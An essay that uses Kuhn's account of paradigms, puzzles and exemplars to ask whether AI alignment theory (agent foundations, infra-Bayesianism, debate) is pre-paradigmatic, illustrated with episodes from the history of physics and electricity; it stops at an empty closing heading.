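# Kuhn's shared standards of solution and whether alignment theory has them

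## Alignment theory and the claim that it lacks a paradigm

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Unlike capability research, which is about how much a system can do, it is about what the system will use its abilities for. Developers usually train a system to score well on a measurable target, which may be a poor stand-in for what they wanted. The system may also learn a goal that matches the target only in the situations it encountered during training.

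Much alignment work is experimental. Researchers train models, inspect their inner workings and try to provoke bad behavior. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part of the field. Theorists ask, for example, what it means for a system to have a goal, or whether a weak supervisor can check the work of a stronger one. They produce definitions, theorems, impossibility results, and algorithms that nobody expects to run on a real computer.

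The case for alignment theory starts from the fact that researchers cannot experiment on the systems many of them worry about most, which are more capable than any that exist. They also disagree about how much they can learn about those systems from today's models. Optimists expect methods that align weaker systems to work on stronger ones. Pessimists think success on a weaker system may be almost no evidence about a stronger one, and that developers may not get a second attempt. A theorem applies to future systems as well as present ones if its assumptions are true of them. That is a demanding condition, and much of the dispute over alignment theory is about it.

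### Why theorists wanted a new account of agents

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A standard account of rational agents already exists. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. When it observes evidence e, it updates:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e)

It then takes the action with the highest expected utility under these new weights. The usual guarantees that such an agent will learn to act well assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

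The assumption is harmless for a chess program, because the program is not part of the board. An AI system working in the world, however, runs on a computer that is part of that world. Theorists call such a system an embedded agent. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained in his Alignment Newsletter that the true hypothesis about such an environment would have to include a precise model of the agent, and that an agent usually cannot contain a perfect model of itself.

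Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks a mathematical account of goal-directed agents, including embedded ones. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers there reasoned roughly that if the standard theory fails for the systems that cause concern, then nobody can yet state precisely what it would mean for one of them to be safe, and that safety has to be defined before it can be guaranteed.

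Other programs share the concern but have different starting points. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies agents using computational learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving how well a learner can do with a given amount of data and time. John Wentworth studies natural abstractions. He hypothesizes that different minds learning about the same world will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, so human concepts would have counterparts inside an AI system. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have proved theorems that state conditions under which any agent that performs well over a wide range of tasks must carry information equivalent to a model of its environment.

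The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on neural networks more than on ideal agents. Its theorists are trying to define formally what counts as an explanation of a network's behavior. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate protocols in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems argue before a weaker judge, and theorists try to prove on which questions the honest side can win.

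### What people mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn used it in two senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a research community shares, including its models and values. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that the community uses as a model for solving and judging others. A field is pre-paradigmatic while rival schools compete in it and no achievement serves all of them as a model.

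Alignment researchers adopted the term "pre-paradigmatic" and use it mainly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much alignment theory first appears, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work. Dovetail, a group that does research in agent foundations, defines a pre-paradigmatic field in *Pre-paradigmatic* as one with no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods with which researchers make progress. The group adds that people in the field do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. That is why many of Dovetail's own research problems involve finding a definition or what the field calls deconfusion, which means getting clear enough about an idea to reason about it without contradiction.

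*A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses a different definition, taken from the American Psychological Association. It defines a pre-paradigmatic science as one at a primitive stage, before there is a consensus about "the true nature of the subject matter and how to approach it". The guide concludes that there is no universally accepted description of the alignment problem.

Dovetail claims agreement about the problems and disagreement about the tools, whereas on the APA's definition the disagreement extends to the problem itself. These claims could both be true, since people can point to the same cluster of worries and still describe it in incompatible ways. But they suggest different remedies, because a field that agrees on its problems can wait for someone to solve one, while a field without that agreement may not recognize a solution when it appears.

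Both definitions also use the broad sense of "paradigm", and neither mentions solved problems. That omission fits a complaint from inside the field that people use the word without a shared or precise model behind it, and that most of them have probably not read Kuhn. The guide notes that some prefer "non-paradigmatic" because they think the field may never converge on a single paradigm. Others deny that much of the field lacks a paradigm. They argue that much alignment research consists of choosing an existing framework and designing a mechanism within it, as is normal in a settled science, and that talk of a missing paradigm describes the communities around LessWrong better than it describes the alignment problem.

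Even in this loose form, people draw practical advice from the label. Wentworth has told researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and strategy, since they cannot count on readers to share them. Critics of that advice stay closer to Kuhn's text and point out that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that practitioners of every school already regard as acute. They conclude that a researcher should find out which problems the other schools care about and solve one of those, using whatever frame is available.

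### The comparison with complexity theory

Like alignment theory, complexity theory is young and mathematical, but by common consent it has a paradigm in the broad sense. Complexity theorists classify computational problems by the resources, such as time or memory, that a computer needs to solve them. Most of their results belong to a few types, including algorithms and lower bounds. An algorithm shows that a certain amount of a resource is enough to solve a problem, and a lower bound shows that no method of a given kind can solve it with less than a certain amount.

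Sorting has a simple lower bound on the number of comparisons it requires. A list of n different items has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). If a method works only by comparing two items at a time, each comparison gives one yes-or-no answer, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. To sort every list, the method needs 2^k ≥ n!, which means at least log₂(n!) comparisons, or roughly n log₂ n for long lists. Known algorithms come close to this bound, so the question of how many comparisons are needed is nearly settled.

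A specialist who reads about a new lower bound can quickly place it by checking which model of computation it covers, which problem it concerns, and how far it improves on the previous bound. She also knows that theorists want such bounds in order to separate classes of problems, most famously to show that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Her colleagues may dispute whether the new technique will ever reach that goal, but they will agree on what kind of result it is, and she can identify it without knowing who wrote the paper. A reader of alignment theory, by contrast, often has to guess which school a piece belongs to from the author's name and a few keywords.

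Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, is an example of work that is hard to place. It responds to the embedded agent's difficulty by allowing hypotheses that don't describe every part of the world. In Shah's example, the environment is an endless sequence of bits. The even bits come from flips of a possibly biased coin, and the agent knows nothing about the odd bits. An orthodox Bayesian would still have to assign probabilities to the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, and picks the action with the best worst case across the set.

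This rule has a problem when the agent learns. Suppose the set contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent observes an event E to which A gave probability 0.5 and B gave 0.01. The observation should count in favor of A, so Kosoy and Diffractor scale each distribution by the probability it gave to E, without rescaling the results to sum to one. But if utilities run from 0 to 1, the scaled expected utility under B is at most 0.01. B will therefore nearly always look like the worst case, and the agent will plan for the distribution that the evidence counts against.

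Their repair is to attach a number b to each distribution, for the utility the agent would have collected had E not happened. Suppose, for example, that the agent expects a utility of 0.8 without E under either distribution, and that a certain action brings 0.6 given E under A. A then scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, while B scores at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so A is now the worst case. This rule also makes the agent dynamically consistent, meaning that if it plans in advance to do Y on seeing X, it still wants to do Y once it has seen X.

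A reader can accept the proofs and still wonder what they achieve. Shah wrote that he understood the work well enough to summarize it only after a podcast episode on the subject. He called it significant progress toward an account of embedded agency, but said in the same passage that he did not yet have a better philosophical understanding of the problem. He also saw no reason why the work had to use worst-case reasoning, and said that best-case reasoning might give the same results with suitable changes elsewhere. So an expert who had followed the mathematics and liked it could not tell whether one of its main parts was essential or arbitrary.

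The comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment. Complexity theorists study an abstraction they defined, so a theorem about it can completely answer a question they posed. Alignment theorists want real systems to behave well, and a correct theorem always leaves open whether its terms match anything engineers will build. Some of the difficulty in placing results may come from this gap between theorems and real systems, and would remain even if every theorist adopted the same concepts.

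### Fragmentation or pluralism of methods

The difficulty can be read in two ways. One reading is that alignment theory suffers from fragmentation. Each program has its own success standard, meaning what it accepts as showing that a problem is solved, so groups cannot recognize one another's successes. The other reading is that the field has a pluralism of methods, in which groups work differently but can recognize and use one another's successes. Shah's verdict fits either reading. He works outside Kosoy's program and still saw progress in its result, which favors pluralism, but he could not say exactly what the progress was.

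Defenders of pluralism can point out that "make AI systems behave well" leaves open both which systems are meant and what good behavior is. One group may be working on the first question while another works on the second and a third tries out solutions that assume provisional answers to both. Their results would look unrelated but still fit together. Those who suspect fragmentation reply that nothing ensures that the results will fit. In an experimental science, rival theories predict different observations, and failed predictions eliminate some of them over time. Alignment programs differ most about systems that do not exist yet, so a program can continue for years without encountering a result that its members would count as a failure.

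Whether the field is fragmented or plural affects what a researcher should work on and whom she should write for. In a fragmented field, a researcher who joins a program also chooses the only people able to judge her work, and outsiders learn little from their praise. It would then make sense for her to spend time stating her assumptions, or to pick problems that outsiders already care about. If the field is plural, she can specialize and trust that others will use what she proves.

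Funders also have to judge whether the field is plural or fragmented, because they rely on expert opinion. An expert from one program can give useful advice on a proposal from another if the field is plural, but if it is fragmented, that advice may reflect little more than how much the two programs differ. A funder who concludes that the field is fragmented has reason to pay for work that examines foundations, such as critical reviews of a program's assumptions or meetings where rivals try to find the exact step at which they disagree.

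A funder who mistakes fragmentation for pluralism may support half a dozen programs whose results nobody can combine. A funder who makes the opposite mistake may press everyone into a single formulation of the problem before anybody knows whether it is the right one, and fields have historically needed decades to replace a bad first paradigm. People who expect very capable AI soon doubt that alignment has that long. Grants can also help create the condition they are meant to address, because funders who reward work for being pre-paradigmatic give researchers a reason to keep it that way.

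## How a solved problem sets the standard for the next one

Kuhn arrived at the idea of a paradigm by comparing social scientists with natural scientists. He spent 1958–59 at a research center whose members were mostly social scientists, and he noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Kuhn (1962) recalls in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that he doubted physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, yet they seldom argued about them. He explained the difference by proposing that natural scientists recognize certain achievements as solutions and use them as models for further work, which they can do without agreeing on what makes a solution good.

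If that is right, disagreement among alignment theorists about how to define success matters less than it seems to. Whether they share any solved problem whose solution they copy is more important.

### Puzzles

Kuhn called the ordinary research of a mature science "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. Physicists who set out to measure a wavelength usually know roughly what result to expect, but not how to obtain it. When a project gives a result outside the expected range, colleagues usually blame the researcher rather than the theory.

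A puzzle in this sense must meet two conditions, one of which is that it has an assured solution. Suppose someone mixes pieces at random from two jigsaw boxes. A clever person might still fit them together, but failing would not show a lack of skill, so the mixture is not a puzzle. Scientists get their assurance from the paradigm, which gives them a way to choose problems they can assume to be solvable as long as they take the paradigm for granted. They may be wrong about a particular problem, but the assumption gives a researcher who fails a reason to keep trying. It also leads the community to set aside problems that do not fit the paradigm, including some that matter a great deal to society.

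The other condition is a limit on which solutions are admissible and how one may reach them. A child who makes an attractive abstract picture by scattering jigsaw pieces on a table has not solved the jigsaw. The solver has to use every piece, turn the plain sides down, and join the pieces without forcing them until no holes remain. Similarly, a physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light has to show from established optical theory that its readings are the wavelengths of that theory. If she cannot, her colleagues may conclude that she has measured nothing.

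The moon gave eighteenth-century astronomers a hard puzzle of this kind. In Newton's theory, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ attract each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Scientists who tried to derive the moon's observed motion from this law and Newton's laws of motion kept failing. Some proposed a law that departed from the inverse square at small distances. For example, adding a term proportional to 1/r⁴ could alter the moon's predicted orbit while hardly affecting those of the planets, because the term shrinks so quickly with distance. An astronomer could then have adjusted the term to fit the observations. In Kuhn's view, however, this would have defined a new puzzle instead of solving the old one, which was to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws as they stood. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found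 out how to apply it to the moon.

The episode supports Kuhn's description, because astronomers had a possible way to match the data and did not settle for it. But their loyalty to Newton was also a gamble, since nobody could have known in 1745 that the inverse-square law would pass this test. The same loyalty later failed with Mercury, whose orbit astronomers could fully explain only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravitation.

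### What scientists do with an exemplar

Some of the limits on solutions are explicit laws, like Newton's. Others are assumptions about what the world contains. After about 1630, for example, most physical scientists believed that nature consists of tiny particles in motion, so they expected explanations to reduce phenomena to the shapes and movements of particles. But Kuhn thought these limits come from something more basic, the concrete solved problems he later called exemplars.

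The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes three functions of an exemplar. Scientists find new puzzles in it, learn from it how to approach them, and measure proposed solutions against it. Johannes Kepler's work on Mars is a good example. Kepler showed that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Wray, in the study guide *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, explains that astronomers then used this solution as a template for other planets, moons and comets. Each of those bodies must have its own orbit, so astronomers had an obvious series of new questions. They also had a method, although every new case took some ingenuity because the parameters differed. And they could compare a proposed orbit for any other body with the orbit of Mars.

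An exemplar can also change the standard itself. Many people in the seventeenth century objected that Newton's theory of gravitation had bodies attracting one another across empty space with no mechanism to connect them, whereas Descartes had at least offered whirling vortices of matter. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory as a model, they stopped treating the lack of a mechanism as an objection. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's law of electrical attraction lacked one too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the likeness of his equation to Newton's even counted in its favor. Physicists had changed their standard of success by accepting a different solution as the one to imitate, without having to write a new standard.

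### One law, several equations

In a 1969 postscript to the book, Kuhn described in more detail how people learn from exemplars. His main example was Newton's second law, f = ma, which states that the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. A student who has memorized the formula cannot yet do much with it, because in each new situation she has to work out what the force and the acceleration are.

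Free fall is the simplest case. The force is the body's weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If s is the distance the body has fallen, its acceleration is the second derivative of s with respect to time, so the law becomes:

mg = m d²s/dt²

The mass cancels, and it follows that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

Now suppose that the body hangs as a bob on a string of length l, at an angle θ to the vertical. The string keeps the bob on a circular arc, so only the part of its weight that points along the arc, mg sin θ, can change its speed. The distance along the arc is lθ, which makes the acceleration l d²θ/dt². Because the weight pulls the bob back toward the vertical, against the direction in which θ increases, the equation needs a minus sign:

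mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

These two equations do not look much alike. The unknown in the pendulum equation is an angle, and the sine comes from the geometry of the string. For a pair of masses connected by springs, the student needs two equations, and the first can be written like this, with s₁ and s₂ for the positions of the masses, k₁ and k₂ for the stiffness of the springs, and d for a constant:

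m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d)

Kuhn called f = ma a "law-sketch" because physicists do not calculate with it directly. They design a version for the case in front of them, and no rule in the textbook covers how to do so. Most physics students, he noted, have read a chapter, felt that they understood it perfectly, and then been unable to solve the problems at the end. The difficulty usually disappears when a student sees that a problem is like one she has already solved. After enough practice, she sees new situations as other physicists do.

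A sociologist studying physicists from outside might observe that they all write f = ma and that none of them disputes it. She would still know very little about what they agree on, because most of their agreement is about how to apply the formula.

Researchers extend old solutions to new problems in much the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its original height on a second slope of any steepness. He came to see this as the same situation as a pendulum whose weight is all at one point.

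Christiaan Huygens then took up pendulums whose weight is spread out, such as a swinging rod. He wanted to find the length L of a point pendulum that would swing in time with such a body. He imagined the body as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums tied together, and he asked what would happen if the ties vanished in mid-swing. Each point would fly up to its own height, but their common center of gravity would rise only as high as the place from which it had started to fall. A point moving at speed v can rise by v²/2g, and the points farther from the pivot move faster in proportion to their distance. In modern notation, if the points have masses mᵢ and distances rᵢ from the pivot, and the whole body has mass M and its center of gravity at distance R, Huygens's condition gives:

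L = Σ mᵢrᵢ² / (MR)

For a uniform rod that hangs from one end, L is two-thirds of the length of the rod.

Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's analysis of the pendulum to work out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank. Over a very short time, the center of gravity of the water in the tank and the jet sinks slightly. Bernoulli imagined that each particle of water then rises separately as far as its speed can carry it, and he required the center of gravity to rise by as much as it had sunk. If the tank is wide and the hole is small, the water inside hardly moves. A small mass of water leaves the hole at speed v, while the same mass in effect disappears from the surface at a height h above it. The height this mass could rise, v²/2g, must therefore equal h, so v = √(2gh).

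All three problems depend on one principle, which people at the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn remarked that these words would mean almost nothing to someone who did not know the problems, because she would not know what counts as the potential ascent of water leaving a tank.

The history is good evidence that Huygens and Bernoulli reasoned by analogy with earlier solutions, but weaker evidence that they had to. Kuhn himself noted that physics students can now solve all three problems by other means, and a general law such as the conservation of energy can replace some of these analogies. However, students learn to apply that law from worked examples too.

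### Why exemplars come before rules

Kuhn also made the stronger claim that a community can do normal science without a full set of rules, even an unspoken one. Scientists can agree that Newton, Lavoisier or Maxwell solved a group of important problems and still disagree, sometimes without being aware of it, about which features make those solutions good. He supported this with an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that no set of features belongs to all games and only to games. People recognize a new game because it resembles other activities they have learned to call games. Kuhn suggested that scientists recognize a legitimate problem or a good solution in a similar way.

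Kuhn had several reasons for thinking that science works this way. Historians who try to state the rules a scientific community followed usually end up with a formulation that some of its members would have rejected. They can identify the community's exemplars much more easily, from its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. Scientists also learn theories together with applications from the start, and Kuhn thought they were little better than laypeople at describing the foundations of their own field. They tend to debate rules when they have lost confidence in their exemplars or do not yet share any. Such debates are frequent while schools still compete, and at that stage they do more to distinguish the schools than to unite them.

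A written criterion of success is therefore neither necessary for a paradigm nor proof that a field has one. Many careful statements of what would count as progress may even be a sign that researchers lack a solution they can point to. Published research agendas are therefore not reliable evidence of a paradigm in alignment theory. Better evidence would be which results newcomers rework as exercises, and which older results theorists mention to show that a new one is worth having.

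Kuhn's theory may be impossible to test where rules are concerned, because a defender can always reply that scientists agree on the rules tacitly. Claims about exemplars are easier to test, because people have to publish and teach exemplars for others to learn from them. If nobody can name a solved problem that members of a field study and imitate, that is evidence that the field has no paradigm in the narrow sense.

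People can also use the same word while relying on different exemplars. Kuhn reported that an investigator asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Neither hesitated, since each had learned what a molecule is by solving the problems of his own specialty. So written definitions are still useful even if Kuhn is right about rules, because they can reveal hidden differences like this one.

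### What else a community shares

By 1969 Kuhn was calling the paradigm in the broad sense a "disciplinary matrix". He described four of its parts and said there were others.

- Symbolic generalizations are formulas or statements that members use without question, such as f = ma. Many of them also serve as definitions. To accept Ohm's law, I = V/R, physicists had to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and Kuhn thought that this was why they opposed it so strenuously.
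- Models range from beliefs about what things really are, such as the belief that heat is the motion of the parts of a body, to helpful comparisons, such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls.
- Values are the qualities that members want in their predictions and theories. Different communities often have the same values, which helps natural scientists to feel that they belong to one larger group.
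- Exemplars account for most of the differences between specialties. All physicists start with the inclined plane and the orbits of the planets. Later, solid-state physicists and field theorists still share the Schrödinger equation, but only its more elementary applications are common to both.

A community can remain intact even when its members disagree about one of these parts. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists used the same laws about the proportions in which elements combine while arguing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. They could judge one another's analyses without settling that question.

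People who share a value may apply it differently. Einstein and Niels Bohr both wanted physics to be consistent, but early quantum theory combined classical mechanics with new rules that conflicted with it. Einstein found the inconsistency intolerable and thought it made normal research impossible, while Bohr saw it as a difficulty that ordinary work would eventually remove.

In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed five values that scientists use to choose between theories. A theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts it was designed for. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers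 to new phenomena or to relationships they had not noticed.

These values do not settle every choice. Copernicus's sun-centered theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favored Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary earth. Simplicity favored Copernicus only if one judged it by the number of circles needed to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions, which was one per planet for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy. Computing a planet's position took about as much labor under either system. Even accuracy can favor one theory for some phenomena and its rival for others. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than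 their ores do.

Kuhn thought that a scientific community benefits when its members weigh the same values differently, because this spreads the risk among them. Normal research would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, but there would be few or no revolutions if no scientist ever did.

When two alignment theorists disagree about the worth of a result, they may share the same values but weigh them differently, as Einstein and Bohr did. Or they may have learned from different exemplars (solved problems), as the physicist and the chemist had. An outsider who hears only their verdicts cannot tell which is the case.

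### The charge of ambiguity

Kuhn's critics complained from the start that they could not tell what a paradigm was. In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi quotes a 1961 letter from the chemist James Conant, who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science, warning that readers might dismiss Kuhn for using the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Margaret Masterman made the most famous complaint in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). She counted twenty-one senses of the word according to Kindi, and twenty-two according to Kuhn.

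Masterman, a sympathetic reader, sorted the senses of "paradigm" into three groups. Metaphysical paradigms are beliefs about the world or ways of seeing it. Sociological paradigms are sets of habits, or achievements that a community recognizes. Construct paradigms, or artefact paradigms, are things scientists can use, such as a technique, a picture or an apparatus. She argued that the construct sense is the fundamental one, because nobody can solve a puzzle with a worldview alone. In her account, a new science begins with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to the field. The developed theory usually comes much later.

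In his 1969 reply, Kuhn attributed most of the variation in his use of "paradigm" to careless style. For example, he had sometimes called Newton's laws a paradigm and at other times part of one. With such cases cleaned up, two senses remained, which he named the disciplinary matrix and the exemplar. He also addressed a circular definition in the original book, which had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. He now said that historians should first identify the community from its members' training, correspondence and citations, and only then look for what its members share.

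The reply makes the word usable but leaves some ambiguity. Wray still finds three main senses in the book. One is simply a scientific theory, whereas Masterman stressed that a paradigm can function before there is any theory. Kuhn wrote in 1969 that the term succeeded partly because almost anyone could interpret it in almost any way (quoted in Rosing 1992).

Masterman also argued that if a paradigm is an achievement a community has already recognized, researchers in a new science cannot know whether they are following one. Kuhn's exemplars are mostly solutions that have already succeeded, so his definition does not help anyone identify in advance the trick that will later become a model. Her essay warns of "premature" normal science, in which researchers follow a fashion and imitate one another without checking that the technique suits their field. She thought this was happening around her,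 especially where computers gave an impression of scientific efficiency. Imitation alone therefore does not show that a field has a good exemplar, because the imitated solution must also be a genuine one, and it may take years to find out whether it is.

### The charge of irrationalism

Other critics, including Lakatos (1968) in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, objected that Kuhn had made science irrational. Kuhn later complained that people accused him of reducing the choice of theories to "mob psychology". If scientists judge solutions by their likeness to other solutions, and no rule defines that likeness, they can seem to be relying on private intuition.

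Kuhn answered that members of a community share these intuitions, which the community has tested over time and new members acquire through training. He also held that the intuitions can be analyzed, and he was experimenting with a computer program to study how people learn to see things as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him by comparing these intuitions to seeing a family likeness, which people do without applying any rule of rationality and which nobody considers irrational.

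Kuhn gave a separate account of how scientists choose between whole theories. In a mathematical proof, the parties accept the premises and rules of inference in advance, so they can retrace the steps until one of them finds a mistake. When scientists disagree about premises, they have to persuade one another. Kuhn insisted that they still have good reasons to appeal to, the ones philosophers usually list, such as accuracy and simplicity. But he thought these reasons function as values, which two people can weigh differently without either making an error. He also rejected the charge of relativism, arguing that an uncommitted observer could tell later theories from earlier ones by signs such as the accuracy of their predictions and the number of problems they solve. But he did not think later theories come closer to the truth about what exists.

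Some philosophers think that this answer concedes too much. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because calling accuracy or simplicity a value suggests that scientists are free to choose it. If two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but people with opposing values may agree to differ. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, argues that Kuhn's values have no grounding in a theory of knowledge and provide only a minimal kind of objectivity. Sankey wants methods that reliably lead to the truth. Kuhn could not defend his values in that way, because he had given up the idea that theories approach the truth.

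Combining shared values also raises a formal difficulty. Suppose that accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. A scientist who follows the majority of her values will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so she has no best theory. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to theory choice. With three or more options, no procedure that meets a few plausible conditions can always combine such rankings into a single overall ranking. Marcoci and Nguyen (2019), in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, explain why this would be worse than what Kuhn admitted, which was that shared values leave the choice partly open. If Okasha is right, shared values cannot determine the choice at all. Marcoci and Nguyen look for a solution in Kuhn's own claim that subjective elements play a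 part in the choice.

Even if their solution works for one scientist, it does not explain why a whole community should end up with the same theory. Kuhn wrote that the group makes the effective decision, and that most members eventually find one set of arguments stronger. Yet he had also argued that these members weigh their values differently, and *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* treats how consensus forms as a problem his account leaves unsolved.

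## How competing schools become one field

Physics students today learn that light consists of photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in others like particles. In the late nineteenth century, students learned that light is a wave, and in the eighteenth they learned from Newton's *Opticks* that it is a stream of particles. Kuhn counted each of these changes as a scientific revolution, in which nearly the whole field moved from one accepted account to another. Before Newton, the field had no accepted account, and *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of Kuhn's book, describes the optics of that time as a contest between schools.

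Some writers held that bodies give off particles of light. Others thought that light is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the eye sends out something that interacts with the medium. Each school drew support from a wider philosophy, such as Aristotle's or Plato's, and built its case on the optical effects it could explain best. Each school explained the remaining effects by adding special assumptions, or left them for later. Anyone who wrote a book on optics had to start from the foundations and could choose fairly freely which experiments to discuss. These writers argued with the other schools as much as they studied light.

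Kuhn insisted that the members of these schools were scientists, and Newton used concepts and techniques that all the schools had contributed. But Kuhn thought the schools' combined work added up to something less than a science.

### Electricity before and after Franklin

Early research on electricity shows in more detail how such a contest can end. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were, by Kuhn's estimate, almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Yet most of them read one another's work, and all of them started from some version of the idea that nature consists of particles in motion. Kuhn sorted their theories into three groups by the effects each group treated as basic.

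| Effects the group treated as basic | Effects that gave it trouble |
|---|---|
| Attraction, and the production of electricity by rubbing | Repulsion, which it tended to explain as a mechanical rebound, and conduction, which it put off studying |
| Attraction and repulsion equally | All but the simplest effects of conduction |
| Conduction, with electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors | Many cases of attraction and repulsion |

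The groups disagreed partly about what needed explaining. If someone holds a rubbed glass rod near chaff, the chaff jumps to the rod and then bounces off. A person who thinks of electricity as attraction sees the bounce as ordinary mechanics, and almost none of the early surveys of electrical phenomena mention it. But if repulsion is equally basic, those surveys leave out half of the experiment. Repeating the experiment would not have settled the disagreement, because each side could describe the same bounce in its own way.

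The fluid theorists could not explain many of the known attractions and repulsions, but their theory suggested that electricity, being a fluid, could be bottled. Several tried, and at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar in the 1740s. In its later form, the jar is a glass vessel with metal foil on the inside and outside. The experimenter charges the inside from an electrical machine, and anyone who then touches both surfaces at once gets a violent shock. Kuhn doubted that someone exploring nature at random would ever have found the jar.

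The jar did not behave like a bottle, however. A bottle should fill best if nothing can leak out of it, but a Leyden jar hardly charges at all unless its outer surface is connected to the ground. Benjamin Franklin explained this by supposing that every body normally contains a certain amount of a single electrical fluid. A body with more than its normal amount is positive, and a body with less is negative. The particles of the fluid repel one another, and they cannot pass through glass, although their repulsion acts across it. When the machine puts an extra amount q on the inside, it therefore drives the same amount out of the outer foil and into the ground. For the jar as a whole, the change is:

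(+q) + (−q) = 0

So a charged jar contains the same amount of fluid as an uncharged one, but distributed unevenly. The shock occurs when fluid rushes from the inner foil to the outer one through the experimenter's body. The outer foil must be grounded during charging so that fluid can leave it.

Kuhn considered this explanation the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. After some work by Franklin's immediate successors, the theory accounted about equally well for nearly all the effects that the three groups had divided among themselves. It could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, because in Franklin's theory both have too little fluid, so neither has a surplus that could push the other away. Electricians adopted the theory anyway. Kuhn concluded that a theory must seem better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but that it never explains all the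 relevant facts and is at first mostly a promise of further success.

Franklin's theory soon had a rival. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there are two electrical fluids, and that a neutral body contains equal amounts of both. In Franklin's version, the charge Q of a body is its amount of fluid f minus the normal amount f₀. In Symmer's version, it is the difference between the amounts of the two fluids, p and n:

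Q = f − f₀  or  Q = p − n

If there are two electric fluids, negative bodies repel each other because they have a surplus of the second fluid. Supporters of a single fluid could explain the repulsion by assuming that matter deprived of its fluid repels other such matter, as Franz Aepinus did in the same year. Electricians disagreed about the number of fluids for many years, but they quickly concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides kept using the rest of Franklin's theory. They could agree on which electrical problems Franklin had solved without agreeing on what electricity is.

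Kuhn dated the transition to between 1740 and 1780. Electricians found few new kinds of effect in the half-century after 1740, yet Kuhn thought their writings changed more between the early eighteenth century and the time of Cavendish, Coulomb and Volta than they had between the sixteenth century and the early eighteenth. Later electricians no longer had to defend their foundations, so they could spend years on narrow questions. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb already accepted that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he knew to look for the force between point charges and built special apparatus to measure it. Electricians also began to publish articles for one another instead of books for the educated public.

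Some people never converted. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe at mid-century, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil. Kuhn observed that a profession stops reading such people. This makes consensus harder to use as evidence, because a field can become more unanimous by changing who belongs to it. The electricians had a good reason to agree, since Franklin's theory explained most of what the rival groups had cared about, but another field might agree because one school controls the jobs.

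### What debates over standards reveal

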